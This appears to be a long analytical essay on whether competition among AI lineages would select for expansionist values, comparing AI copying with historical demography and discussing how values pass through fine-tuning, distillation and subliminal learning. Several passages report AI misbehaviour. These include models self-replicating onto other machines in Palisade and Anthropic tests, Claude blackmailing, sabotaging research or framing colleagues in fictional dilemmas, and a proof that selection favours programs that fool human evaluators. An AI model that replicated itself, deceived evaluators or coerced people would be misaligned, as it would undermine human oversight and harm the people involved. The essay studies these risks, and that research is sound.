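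Carlsmith also lists the possibility that some values are easier to spread by argument than others. This would not obviously favour expansion. An AI that openly wanted to own everything would probably find it harder to win over people or other AI systems than one that promised to leave them alone. An expansionist AI might hide its aims, but then persuasion would spread the values it pretended to have.

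### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes two contests in which values could matter. One is between civilisations, where those with the "grabbiest" values take more territory. The other is within a civilisation, where the most expansionist members gain control of more of its resources. Buhler expects the second contest to matter far more if it continues, because there is more room for selection within a civilisation than between them. An early AI that permanently fixed its civilisation's values would end that contest, leaving only the one between civilisations.

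Buhler thinks advanced AI could make selection within a civilisation especially fast. A commenter guessed that this selection is fairly weak, because the people trying to control advanced AI seem more grabby than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the race for space has hardly begun, so weak selection today is little evidence of how strong it would be later.

Buhler imagined "pure grabbers", who want to expand, and "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do it safely. If the groups race separately, the pure grabbers should usually win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down, and the project gradually pushes out all but those who do not insist on much.

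Both stories assume that caution slows an agent enough to decide the race. Another commenter doubted this for space travel, because with a good enough engine even a slightly grabby civilisation would spread at almost the speed of light. Sandberg's calculations also suggest that caution could be only a small disadvantage over very long distances. On a journey of a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so a safe grabber that spent the year improving its probes could still arrive first. On Earth, where rival developers may be only months apart, a cautious developer could lose the race by waiting a year.

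## Copying AI systems compared with raising human populations

An advantage shifts the balance between competitors only as fast as its holders can gain people, land or wealth. Historical states needed many years to raise new soldiers and officials. A Roman boy became liable for military service at 17, so a son conceived when Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC would have reached the army after the war had ended. Officials took even longer, and in Ming and Qing China the men who passed the highest civil-service examination were on average in their thirties. By contrast, the owner of a trained AI system can have a thousand copies doing the same job within hours, given enough hardware.

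### How demography limited expansion

Before industrialisation, food limited how many people a territory could support. As Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, a growing population meant smaller plots and lower wages, until deaths caught up with births. England probably had about five million people when the Black Death arrived in 1348, and did not reach that number again until the seventeenth century. A king could force more of his subjects into the army, but that usually left fewer people to farm.

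Rome got around this limit by absorbing the people it conquered, some as citizens and others as allies who owed it soldiers. Polybius reported that in 225 BC Rome and its allies could call on about 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. Hannibal arrived seven years later with about 26,000 men. In 216 BC he destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, killing about 48,000 men by Livy's count. To replace it, Rome bought 8,000 slaves to serve as soldiers and enlisted boys under 17, and within four years it had more than twenty legions in the field. Hannibal won further battles but got few reinforcements, and in 207 BC the Romans destroyed the army his brother was bringing him.

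Even Rome came close to running out of men. The census counted about 270,000 adult male citizens in the 230s BC and only 137,000 in 208 BC, although part of that drop came from defections and from soldiers whom the census missed. In 209 BC, twelve of the thirty Latin colonies, towns that Rome had founded across Italy, refused to send any more men or money. During the war, Philip V of Macedon urged the Greek city of Larissa to enrol more citizens as Rome did, pointing out that the Romans gave citizenship even to freed slaves and had founded almost seventy colonies. Rome's appetite for conquest would have achieved much less without this willingness to take people in.

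Settlers could multiply faster where land was plentiful. Britain's mainland colonies in North America had about 250,000 inhabitants in 1700, and the first United States census counted 3.9 million people in 1790. The population grew about 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, and few populations have grown so fast for so long. This growth depended on immigration, slavery, and land that Native peoples had lost through epidemics and war. French Canada grew quickly too, but only about 10,000 immigrants ever settled there for good. When Britain conquered it in 1760, it had about 70,000 colonists, compared with roughly 1.5 million people in the British colonies, and France had too few people there to hold the enormous territory it claimed.

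Industrialization loosened the Malthusian limit, but governments still had to wait for children to grow up. France had 36 million people in 1871 and under 40 million in 1911, while Germany grew from 41 million to 65 million. The French government had no quick way to produce more young men, so in 1913 it made conscripts serve three years instead of two.

### What a running copy costs

Copying a model's weights is nearly free. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about seven minutes. But running the model requires chips, electricity, and enough fast memory to hold both the weights and the data it is processing.

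Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, assumes that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips loads a model's weights once and shares them among many users. Each extra conversation then needs only its own working memory, which is under 300 megabytes for about 8,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The first copy on a rack therefore needs much more memory than each of the next few hundred. In a simplified calculation, the rack's total output rises with each added conversation up to about 870, when the chips are using all their calculating power. With 25,000 tokens per conversation, the rack reaches that point at about 130 conversations.

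Agents on long tasks keep track of even more text. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's main chips of the latest generation, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens per second in short conversations. If each request required keeping track of 128,000 tokens, they could produce only 500 million per second. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, the slowest speed Epoch allows, that would be enough for about 14 million agents, or about 300 per rack. The chips in one rack can draw roughly 90 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. Each agent would then need roughly 600 watts, several times what a human body uses.

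An AI lineage reproduces by investing in hardware, so its birth rate depends on money, chip factories and power stations. This investment is growing far faster than any large human population ever has. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. In November it reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Total computing power had grown only 2.6 times, and most of the difference came from newer chips that are better at running agents.

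| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A population growing 3% a year | about 23 years | about 78 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | about 2½ years |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | about 5½ months | about 1½ years |

The AI rates can't continue for anywhere near 78 years. Growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York state. If that doubled every nine months, within about five years it would equal all the electricity the world now generates, though more efficient chips would delay this. Money is also a limit. Epoch projected that the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies would overtake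 the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

Malthus's argument could then apply to AI. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) applies it to brain emulations, software that would imitate the workings of particular human brains. As long as an emulation could earn more than the rent on its hardware, somebody would profit by running another. The extra copies would push wages down and hardware prices up until each copy earned just enough to pay for its own computing. AI still seems to be early in this process. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, so there is plenty of work for new copies.

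### Copies that nobody ordered

Nearly all AI copies today exist because somebody pays to run them. A model that could obtain hardware and copy itself there without help would not need a paying owner. Researchers have been measuring how close models are to doing this.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covers the main abilities a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running for a long time. Five leading models succeeded at many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked results on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute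 still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

In 2026, Palisade Research, a US research group, tested models that broke into computers, copied themselves, and used the new copies to attack other machines. Euronews called this the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI (*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, 2026). In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that some models could complete the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Models small enough to run on cheap household devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match the successful models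 by the end of 2026. They think such a replicator might double its numbers in days and would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case for autonomous replication as only speculative because two studies from 2025 point in opposite directions. That rating looks too cautious after the experiments at Palisade and Anthropic. But according to the review, neither study showed a model continuing to replicate without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, and success in a simplified test does not establish that a model could.

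Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a current large model needs so much computing power that its covert spread would be easy to detect. A small model might spread unnoticed for longer, but it would be much less capable than the models in data centres, and it would soon meet a Malthusian limit. If it doubled every three days, it could go from one device to a million in two months, and then it might run short of devices it could enter. Its spread would still be an unusually pure case of selection for acquiring hardware, since no owner would be choosing the copies for any other quality.

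### Whether faster copying favours expansion

Suppose two AI lineages start with equal amounts of hardware. One spends all its income on more hardware, while the other spends some on other aims, so it grows 10% more slowly. The faster one would take about 780 years to outnumber the other by ten to one if it grew 3% a year, as the American colonies did, but about 25 years if it doubled every nine months. A difference in reinvestment too small to matter within the life of one dynasty could therefore matter a lot within a human generation.

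But at either speed, the faster lineage must double about 33 times, growing ten-billion-fold, to get that far ahead. If it only has room to grow a million-fold, it ends up with four times as much hardware as its rival, which still has a fifth of the total. Faster copying produces this lead sooner but doesn't make it larger. A patient lineage with other aims could also avoid falling behind by investing everything now and spending later, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests.

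Selection would probably be harsher once there was no room left to expand. In Shulman's crowded market, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and the losers can no longer afford to run. AI chips generally last several years, so each lineage would have to keep winning these auctions to stay the same size. A lineage that spent a tenth of its income on gardens would have only nine-tenths left to bid with. This is the strongest reason to expect selection for acquiring hardware and energy. But winning depends on ability to pay, so a restrained lineage with better software could outbid a greedier rival that wasted its computing power.

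Conquest might also benefit an AI lineage sooner than it benefited Rome. A conquered Italian town became useful to Rome only if its people would fight for Rome, so Rome had to govern them. An AI lineage that captured a data centre intact could delete the models there and start its own copies within hours, if it could get past the security on the chips. War losses would also matter less to it. Shulman imagines an attack that destroys a rival but leads to retaliation that wipes out 90% of the attackers' own population. Humans would regard that as a catastrophe, but copies that cared only about their group could treat it as an ordinary round of deletion and rebuild with the resources they captured. At the doubling times in the table, recovery would take about 78 years for the fast-growing human population and two and a half years for AI, if enough chip factories survived the war.

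Captured chips lose their value much faster than captured land. Sicilian farmland fed Rome for centuries, but if the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a data centre that holds a tenth of it today will hold less than 4% in a year. While hardware is growing this quickly, a lineage may do better by building new chips than by fighting over existing ones. That would change if growth slowed, because existing chips would keep their share for longer.

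The supply of new chips is also very concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's total to Nvidia's chips, and TSMC alone makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. A government or chipmaker today can refuse to sell to a lineage it fears, whereas an ancient king had no easy way to stop a distant rival's subjects from having children. A lineage that openly seeks to expand could therefore be left unable to grow. This restraint depends on who controls the factories, because an expansionist state or lineage that took them over could cut off everyone else. It would still need machines and materials from many countries to keep the factories running.

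The most basic objection to the inference is that rivals can copy too. If every lineage can double its numbers equally fast, copying leaves their shares unchanged. Copying can only magnify differences that have other causes. It also removes some differences that used to matter, such as the ideas about honour and citizenship that left Sparta short of soldiers. An AI lineage with odd views about family or honour could still add copies whenever it could pay for them.

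Copying also helps restrained lineages defend themselves. A peaceful kingdom under attack had to take farmers away from the harvest and train them. A peaceful AI lineage could stop the copies that were writing novels and, within minutes, use the same chips to run copies that plan its defence. All its hardware would serve as a military reserve, if it also had weapons for those copies to use. An expansionist lineage that kept all its copies ready for war would then have a smaller head start than a king with a standing army had over neighbours who relied on farmers.

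More copies don't bring new skills, either. Rome gained abilities it lacked by absorbing other peoples. Its first army to Sicily, in 264 BC, crossed in ships borrowed from Greek cities in southern Italy such as Naples and Tarentum. An AI lineage that doubles its hardware gets twice as many workers with the same training and the same blind spots. They can still be very useful on a problem that divides into many parts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved problem about the flow of fluids. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* includes this example but also warns that agents with shared weights and infrastructure can all fail together. A rival that found a way to fool one copy might be able to fool all of them.

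New abilities have to come from changing the copies, which takes far more resources than duplicating a file. Hintze tested how well a small language model's abilities could be passed on by training a new model from scratch on its output. After about two days of training on a rented data-centre chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of the original's ability above random guessing on a set of benchmarks. Hintze also tried letting much smaller models copy their own weights with random changes. Those populations died out, improved slightly and then stalled, or lost the ability to change. Duplicating an AI system therefore produces little new variation within a lineage for selection to act on. For now, the useful variation comes from developers, who can fine-tune a copy for a new task and then duplicate the result as widely as their hardware allows.

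## How values pass from one generation to the next

A lineage that outgrows its rivals changes the world's values only if its successors keep its values. If a king conquers half a continent and leaves it to a peaceful son, his success does little to spread his taste for conquest. In biology, heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. For values, it can be measured as the share of a parent's difference from the average that its successors keep. If some rulers are 20 points keener on conquest than the average ruler, and their heirs are 8 points keener, heritability is 40%. A mutation is any change in a value between parent and successor, whether accidental or deliberate.

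### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

The covariance term in the Price equation represents selection, and here it measures whether parents with more of a value leave more successors. The other term, transmission, measures how far those successors differ from their parents on average. *Price's equation made clear* describes transmission as an umbrella term for all change that does not come from changes in frequency, so it includes both deliberate reform and careless upbringing.

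Suppose rulers score 50 out of 100 on average for their appetite for conquest, and those with a greater appetite leave more heirs. If we count each ruler once for every heir, the average rises to 60, so the selection term is 10 points. With a heritability of 40%, the heirs average only 54. The transmission term is therefore −6 points, and more than half the effect of selection disappears in one generation.

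A highly heritable value does not necessarily spread. If every heir were exactly 10 points less keen than the parent, the differences between families would remain the same, but the average would stay at 50.

### How people pass on values

Children learn values from their parents, from other children, and from institutions such as schools, churches and armies. In 1965 the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi questioned 1,669 American high-school seniors and many of their parents. The students had apparently learned their parents' party loyalty much better than their parents' principles. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation between parent and child was 0.47 for party loyalty but only 0.13 on whether a Communist who won an election should be able to take office.

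Religion shows a similar gap. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2020, 81% of American teenagers with a Catholic parent were Catholic, and 55% of those with a mainline Protestant parent were mainline Protestants. But 43% of the parents said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 24% of the teenagers. Some of the teenagers may become more devout as they get older.

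Institutions can pass on values without involving parents. The Ottoman Empire took Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam, and trained them as soldiers and officials. For reasons like this, Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation. A person has two biological parents but can pick up a belief from anyone, and can alter it before passing it on. Nettle thinks biases in what people pass on may explain more about culture than selection does.

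This weakened the link between a state's success and the spread of its founders' values. Hulagu, a grandson of Genghis Khan, sacked Baghdad in 1258 and had the caliph killed. In 1295 Hulagu's great-grandson Ghazan converted to Islam and took the throne of Mongol Persia. Rome conquered the Mediterranean while its people sacrificed to Jupiter, but Christianity later spread through the empire those conquests had built, and in 380 the emperor Theodosius made it the official religion. The Goths and Franks who took over Rome's western provinces were already Christian or became so, and Christianity outlasted Roman rule there.

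A dynasty could lose its founders' culture and still want more territory. The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, and by the mid-eighteenth the Qianlong emperor was complaining that many Manchu soldiers could no longer speak Manchu. Yet in the 1750s he conquered what is now Xinjiang. Measurements of religion and party loyalty therefore only roughly show how well expansionist values passed between generations. A ruler's heirs might have kept those values because they learned them at home, or because they faced the same rivals and temptations.

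### Exact copies of an AI model

An AI lineage can avoid much of this loss by copying a model's weights. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could preserve a society's values for millions of years, explains how digital error correction would protect those values. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and take the majority value. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

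Running a program without errors is harder, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. A computer can do each part of the calculation several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a program with a trillion steps needs about twice as many repetitions of each part as one with a million.

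Error correction works only if errors in different copies are mostly independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one data centre, so a careful owner would keep others far away. Error correction also gives no protection against an owner who decides to change the model. Within those limits, it could preserve far more than writing does, because someone could restart a stored AI model and ask it about a new dilemma, which is impossible with the people who wrote the Bible.

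An exact copy of an AI system can still change once it starts work. Forethought points out that the system has to learn about the world, which could change its goals if they aren't separate from the rest of its thinking. The concepts in its goals can also shift. A system that aims to protect its country would have to decide what that means if the country split in two.

An institution could limit this drift by resetting its systems to a saved state, or by giving several copies different experiences and letting them vote on hard questions. Constant resets would make a system bad at long projects, so Forethought suggests that fresher copies could supervise the experienced ones. Forethought expects an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. That seems plausible for an institution with no serious competitors, but one fighting for survival might not be able to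 spare the resources for so much checking.

Copying an AI's weights perfectly does not guarantee that the copies will act on the same values, because even without any learning, they can behave differently in different settings. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

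### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning starts from a parent model's weights and changes them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to see what happens over several generations. It compares the short descriptions attached to the models, which list details such as licence, languages and task. Its main measure of similarity is based on the terms two descriptions share, with rare terms counted more heavily.

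Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because a child would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. The siblings' extra similarity suggests that developers were changing their models in the same direction.

Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and different tasks in 23% of cases. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the twenty most common licences in which 84% of the licence changes went in the same direction. Models tended to move from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones, or to licences that require people to share their modifications on the same terms. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Descendants also supported fewer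 languages, with a strong drift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

This study shows that many developers with no common plan can push a population of models in one direction, and that later developers often drop restrictions the original developer chose. It doesn't measure how well values survive fine-tuning, because a licence is a legal label, but restraint could be lost in a similar way. If developers removed it from 2% of restrained systems in each generation and nobody put it back, half of those systems would have lost it after about 34 generations. Expansionist values would then spread through the transmission term alone, even if they gave no advantage in growth.

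### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". A company can use this to make a smaller version of its own model or to imitate a rival's. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up much more than what the outputs discuss, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw out any response that contains anything other than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour in this way.

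*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. The instruction to love an animal pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar push, which also changes what it says about animals.

The effect is much stronger between closely related models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They trained student models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

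| Student and teacher | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

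Shared ancestry is therefore unnecessary, but it helps a lot. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises research suggesting that transfer between unrelated models may be easier when the outputs cover many subjects.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and report that it disappears when they train all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. The effect can also depend on context. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, student models mentioned wolves in about 50% of their answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only about 13% when it used none. Before training, they mentioned wolves in 9% of their answers.

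A fondness for wolves is very different from a desire for territory, but deeper values may be passed on in the same way. If so, a company that distils its own model would unintentionally pass on some of that model's values, while a company that distils a rival's model would get mostly skills. Values would then stay within lineages more than skills do, which would make selection between lineages more effective.

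### Training a successor from scratch

A new model trained from scratch does not inherit an older model's weights. Its values come from its training material and from what its developers reward, much as a child's values come from parents, books and schools. Older models can still influence its values by writing some of that material.

Kutasov and colleagues studied which training material works, mainly by further training older Claude models. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refused very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

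A quite different set of examples, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better still. With only 3 million tokens of this material, the rate fell to about 1%, as low as Kutasov and colleagues could get it with about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. An existing model was in effect helping to teach values to another, because most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

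In another experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced their rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they may have learned to describe Claude's beliefs without fully adopting them.

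The documents a model is trained on can also change what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. A successor's values could therefore differ from its predecessor's even if both had the same final training.

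Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment that trained a model on documents portraying AI as either aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

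These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious methods generalise badly and that a few work well. For now, a new model might keep its predecessor's values in ordinary conversations but not in a contest over territory. Developers would have trouble noticing this, because they can test how a model behaves in such a contest only in simulations. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their motives harder to check.

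### When AI systems design their successors

People currently decide how to train each new model, but AI systems do a growing share of the work. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what would happen if each AI program designed its own successors. The theory treats all possible programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, which may have little in common with it, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. Humans can't change what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness.

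Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, since a program could design a worse successor, which designs an even worse one, and so on. Long-run success depends on the whole lineage, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation over a very long time. Suppose one lineage doubles every generation, while another triples for ten generations and then grows by only half each time, because its designs have stopped improving. The second is almost 58 times as large after ten generations, but the first overtakes it about 15 generations later. Selection can therefore favour programs that design good successors over programs that are only successful themselves.

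Harris then adds a condition called locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants will all have the same fitness. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest reachable fitness. Whenever a lineage finds a good design, locked copies protect it from later mistakes. A restrained program's locked copies would stay just as restrained, but they would shrink to a negligible fraction of the population if an expansionist program could reach a higher fitness.

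Harris also proves a result about deception. Suppose fitness is the sum of a contribution from real ability and a contribution from fooling human evaluators, and programs inherit the two independently. With locking and limited fitness, evolution then maximises both. Harris suggests that judging programs by automated tests could reduce selection for fooling people, though programs might still cheat on the tests. The proof would also work if the second contribution came from an appetite for expansion instead of deception. An AI population could then eventually have as much ability and as much appetite for expansion as its designs allow, without trading one for the other.

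In the theory, programs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, all of which matter in a contest between powers. The theory also assumes that a program's fitness never changes, but in a real contest, rivals could study a locked copy until they found a way to beat it.

### How much loss selection can withstand

The first model in Harris's paper is a standard one from biology, in which selection pushes a trait up while mutation pushes it down. A simple version has just two types of lineage, expansionist and restrained. Expansionist lineages grow faster by a fraction s per generation, but a fraction u of their successors become restrained and never change back. If p is the expansionist share, then in the next generation it is

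p′ = p(1 + s)(1 − u)/(1 + sp)

The share stops changing when the growth advantage exactly replaces the losses, which happens at

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s

If this formula gives zero or less, the expansionist type dies out. With an advantage of 5% per generation, the results are:

| Successors that lose the trait in each generation | Final expansionist share | Smallest advantage that would keep the trait alive |
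|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 98% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 79% | 1% |
| 4% | 16% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 43% |

If expansionist lineages reproduce 5% faster than their rivals, they can persist only if fewer than about 4.8% of their descendants lose expansionist values each generation. If 30% did, expansionist lineages that started with half the population would fall below 1% in 13 generations, despite reproducing faster.

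The Pew survey's figure of 81% for Catholics corresponds to a loss of 19%. If expansionist values passed from rulers to heirs at that rate, and nobody else adopted them, conquerors would have needed an advantage of more than 23% per generation to keep their values from dying out. But restrained neighbours also copied conquerors, and peaceful dynasties produced ambitious heirs. A trait that is gained as well as lost can remain common even when families lose it often, though selection then explains less of why it is common.

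AI lineages that copy their values exactly would be close to the table's first row, where an advantage too small for any historian to notice could decide the outcome. With a 5% advantage and a 0.1% loss, an expansionist type that starts at 1% of the population would still need about 97 generations to reach half. That is roughly 2,400 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but less than 50 years if AI generations last six months.

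Faithful copying might also change which values can survive. Harris describes an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest". When mutation is common, a type that does very well only in its exact form can lose to a type that does moderately well in many forms, because most of the first type's offspring are imperfect copies. Similarly, a crude wish for more land might survive a careless upbringing better than a complicated doctrine about when expansion is just. Exact copying would remove the doctrine's disadvantage, so it could help complicated, restrained values more than simple, expansionist ones.

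### Why selection needs variation

Exact copying preserves an AI system's values, whether restrained or expansionist, no matter how many times the system is copied. If every lineage of AI systems began with equally restrained values and copied them exactly, selection could not make expansionist values more common, however intense the competition.

The first AI systems will probably differ somewhat in their values, since companies and governments want different things from them. A single expansionist lineage would be enough for selection to act on, and exact copying would prevent the dilution of values that occurred in conquering dynasties. The values of the first few powerful lineages would therefore matter much more than those of any early kingdom did.

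Each new model will also introduce new variation in values. A lineage could keep its values perfectly by copying the same weights, but it would fall behind rivals that trained better models. Each time it trained a more capable successor, it would have to transmit its values again, using methods that are still unreliable. Restrained lineages face this problem as much as expansionist ones do.

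## Central control over many agents

Even if heirs faithfully inherit a ruler's values, those values shape a large territory only if the people who run it carry them out. No emperor could collect taxes in forty provinces or lead every army in person, so each appointed governors, generals and tax collectors who had their own aims. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the ruler) delegates work to an agent who wants something different and whom the principal cannot fully observe. Under the Roman Republic, for example, companies paid the state a fixed sum for the right to tax a province and kept whatever they could collect beyond that. An AI lineage could instead fill every post with copies of one model.

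### Roman emperors and their armies

Generals were more dangerous to Roman emperors than tax collectors were, because a general strong enough to hold a frontier was often strong enough to take the throne. In 235, the emperor Severus Alexander offered Germanic raiders money instead of fighting them. Soldiers on the Rhine killed him and proclaimed an officer named Maximinus emperor. About two dozen men ruled as emperor over the next fifty years, and most died violently.

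In 260, a quarrel over plunder was enough to split the Roman Empire. Postumus, a commander on the Rhine, defeated raiders and let his troops divide the recovered plunder among themselves. An official at Cologne, who was looking after the emperor Gallienus's young son, demanded that they hand it over. The troops proclaimed Postumus emperor and killed the official and the boy. Postumus and his successors ruled Gaul, Britain and, for a time, Spain until 274.

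Gallienus relied on a mobile cavalry force to deal with such crises, and in 268 its commander rebelled too. Gallienus's own officers murdered him during the siege that followed. Aurelian reunited the empire, but according to ancient historians, a secretary who feared punishment forged a list of officers whom Aurelian supposedly meant to execute, and the officers believed it and killed him.

Dividing power made revolt harder and government more expensive. Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, eventually shared power with three colleagues, roughly doubled the number of provinces, and took troops away from most governors. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated him, complained that people on the state's payroll outnumbered taxpayers.

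Fear of successful generals could also stop a conquest. In AD 47, Corbulo was campaigning east of the Rhine when the emperor Claudius ordered him back across the river. Tacitus mentions the worry that such a distinguished general threatened a timid emperor. But weak control also caused some conquests. Julius Caesar overran Gaul in the 50s BC largely on his own initiative, and in 1931 Japanese officers seized Manchuria without their government's approval. Obedient commanders would have let Claudius conquer more, but they would also have prevented unauthorized conquests like the one in Manchuria.

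### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argued in 2010 that emulated human brains could largely escape the principal-agent problem by forming superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A computer could save an emulation's exact state, and every copy made from the saved file would begin with the same motives. Testers could therefore inspect the software directly, give many copies psychological tests, and stage temptations, such as giving a thousand copies command of a simulated army. The Roman emperor Gallienus had no comparable way to learn what his general Postumus would do with an army.

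Copies may change once they start work. To prevent this, each one works for a limited time and then accepts deletion, and a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it.

Most people would refuse such a job, but Shulman thinks enough would take it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might think being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even a fairly selfish emulation would want its descendants to be loyal to one another, because if it cares equally about two future copies, it will want each to care about the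 other.

Willingness to be deleted would also raise output. People do their best work for only part of the day, but the owner of an emulation could save it at its best moment, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Experiments could bring larger gains. Researchers could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape. Members of a superorganism would cooperate and would not make unauthorised copies of themselves, so the group could profit from its discoveries without help from the courts.

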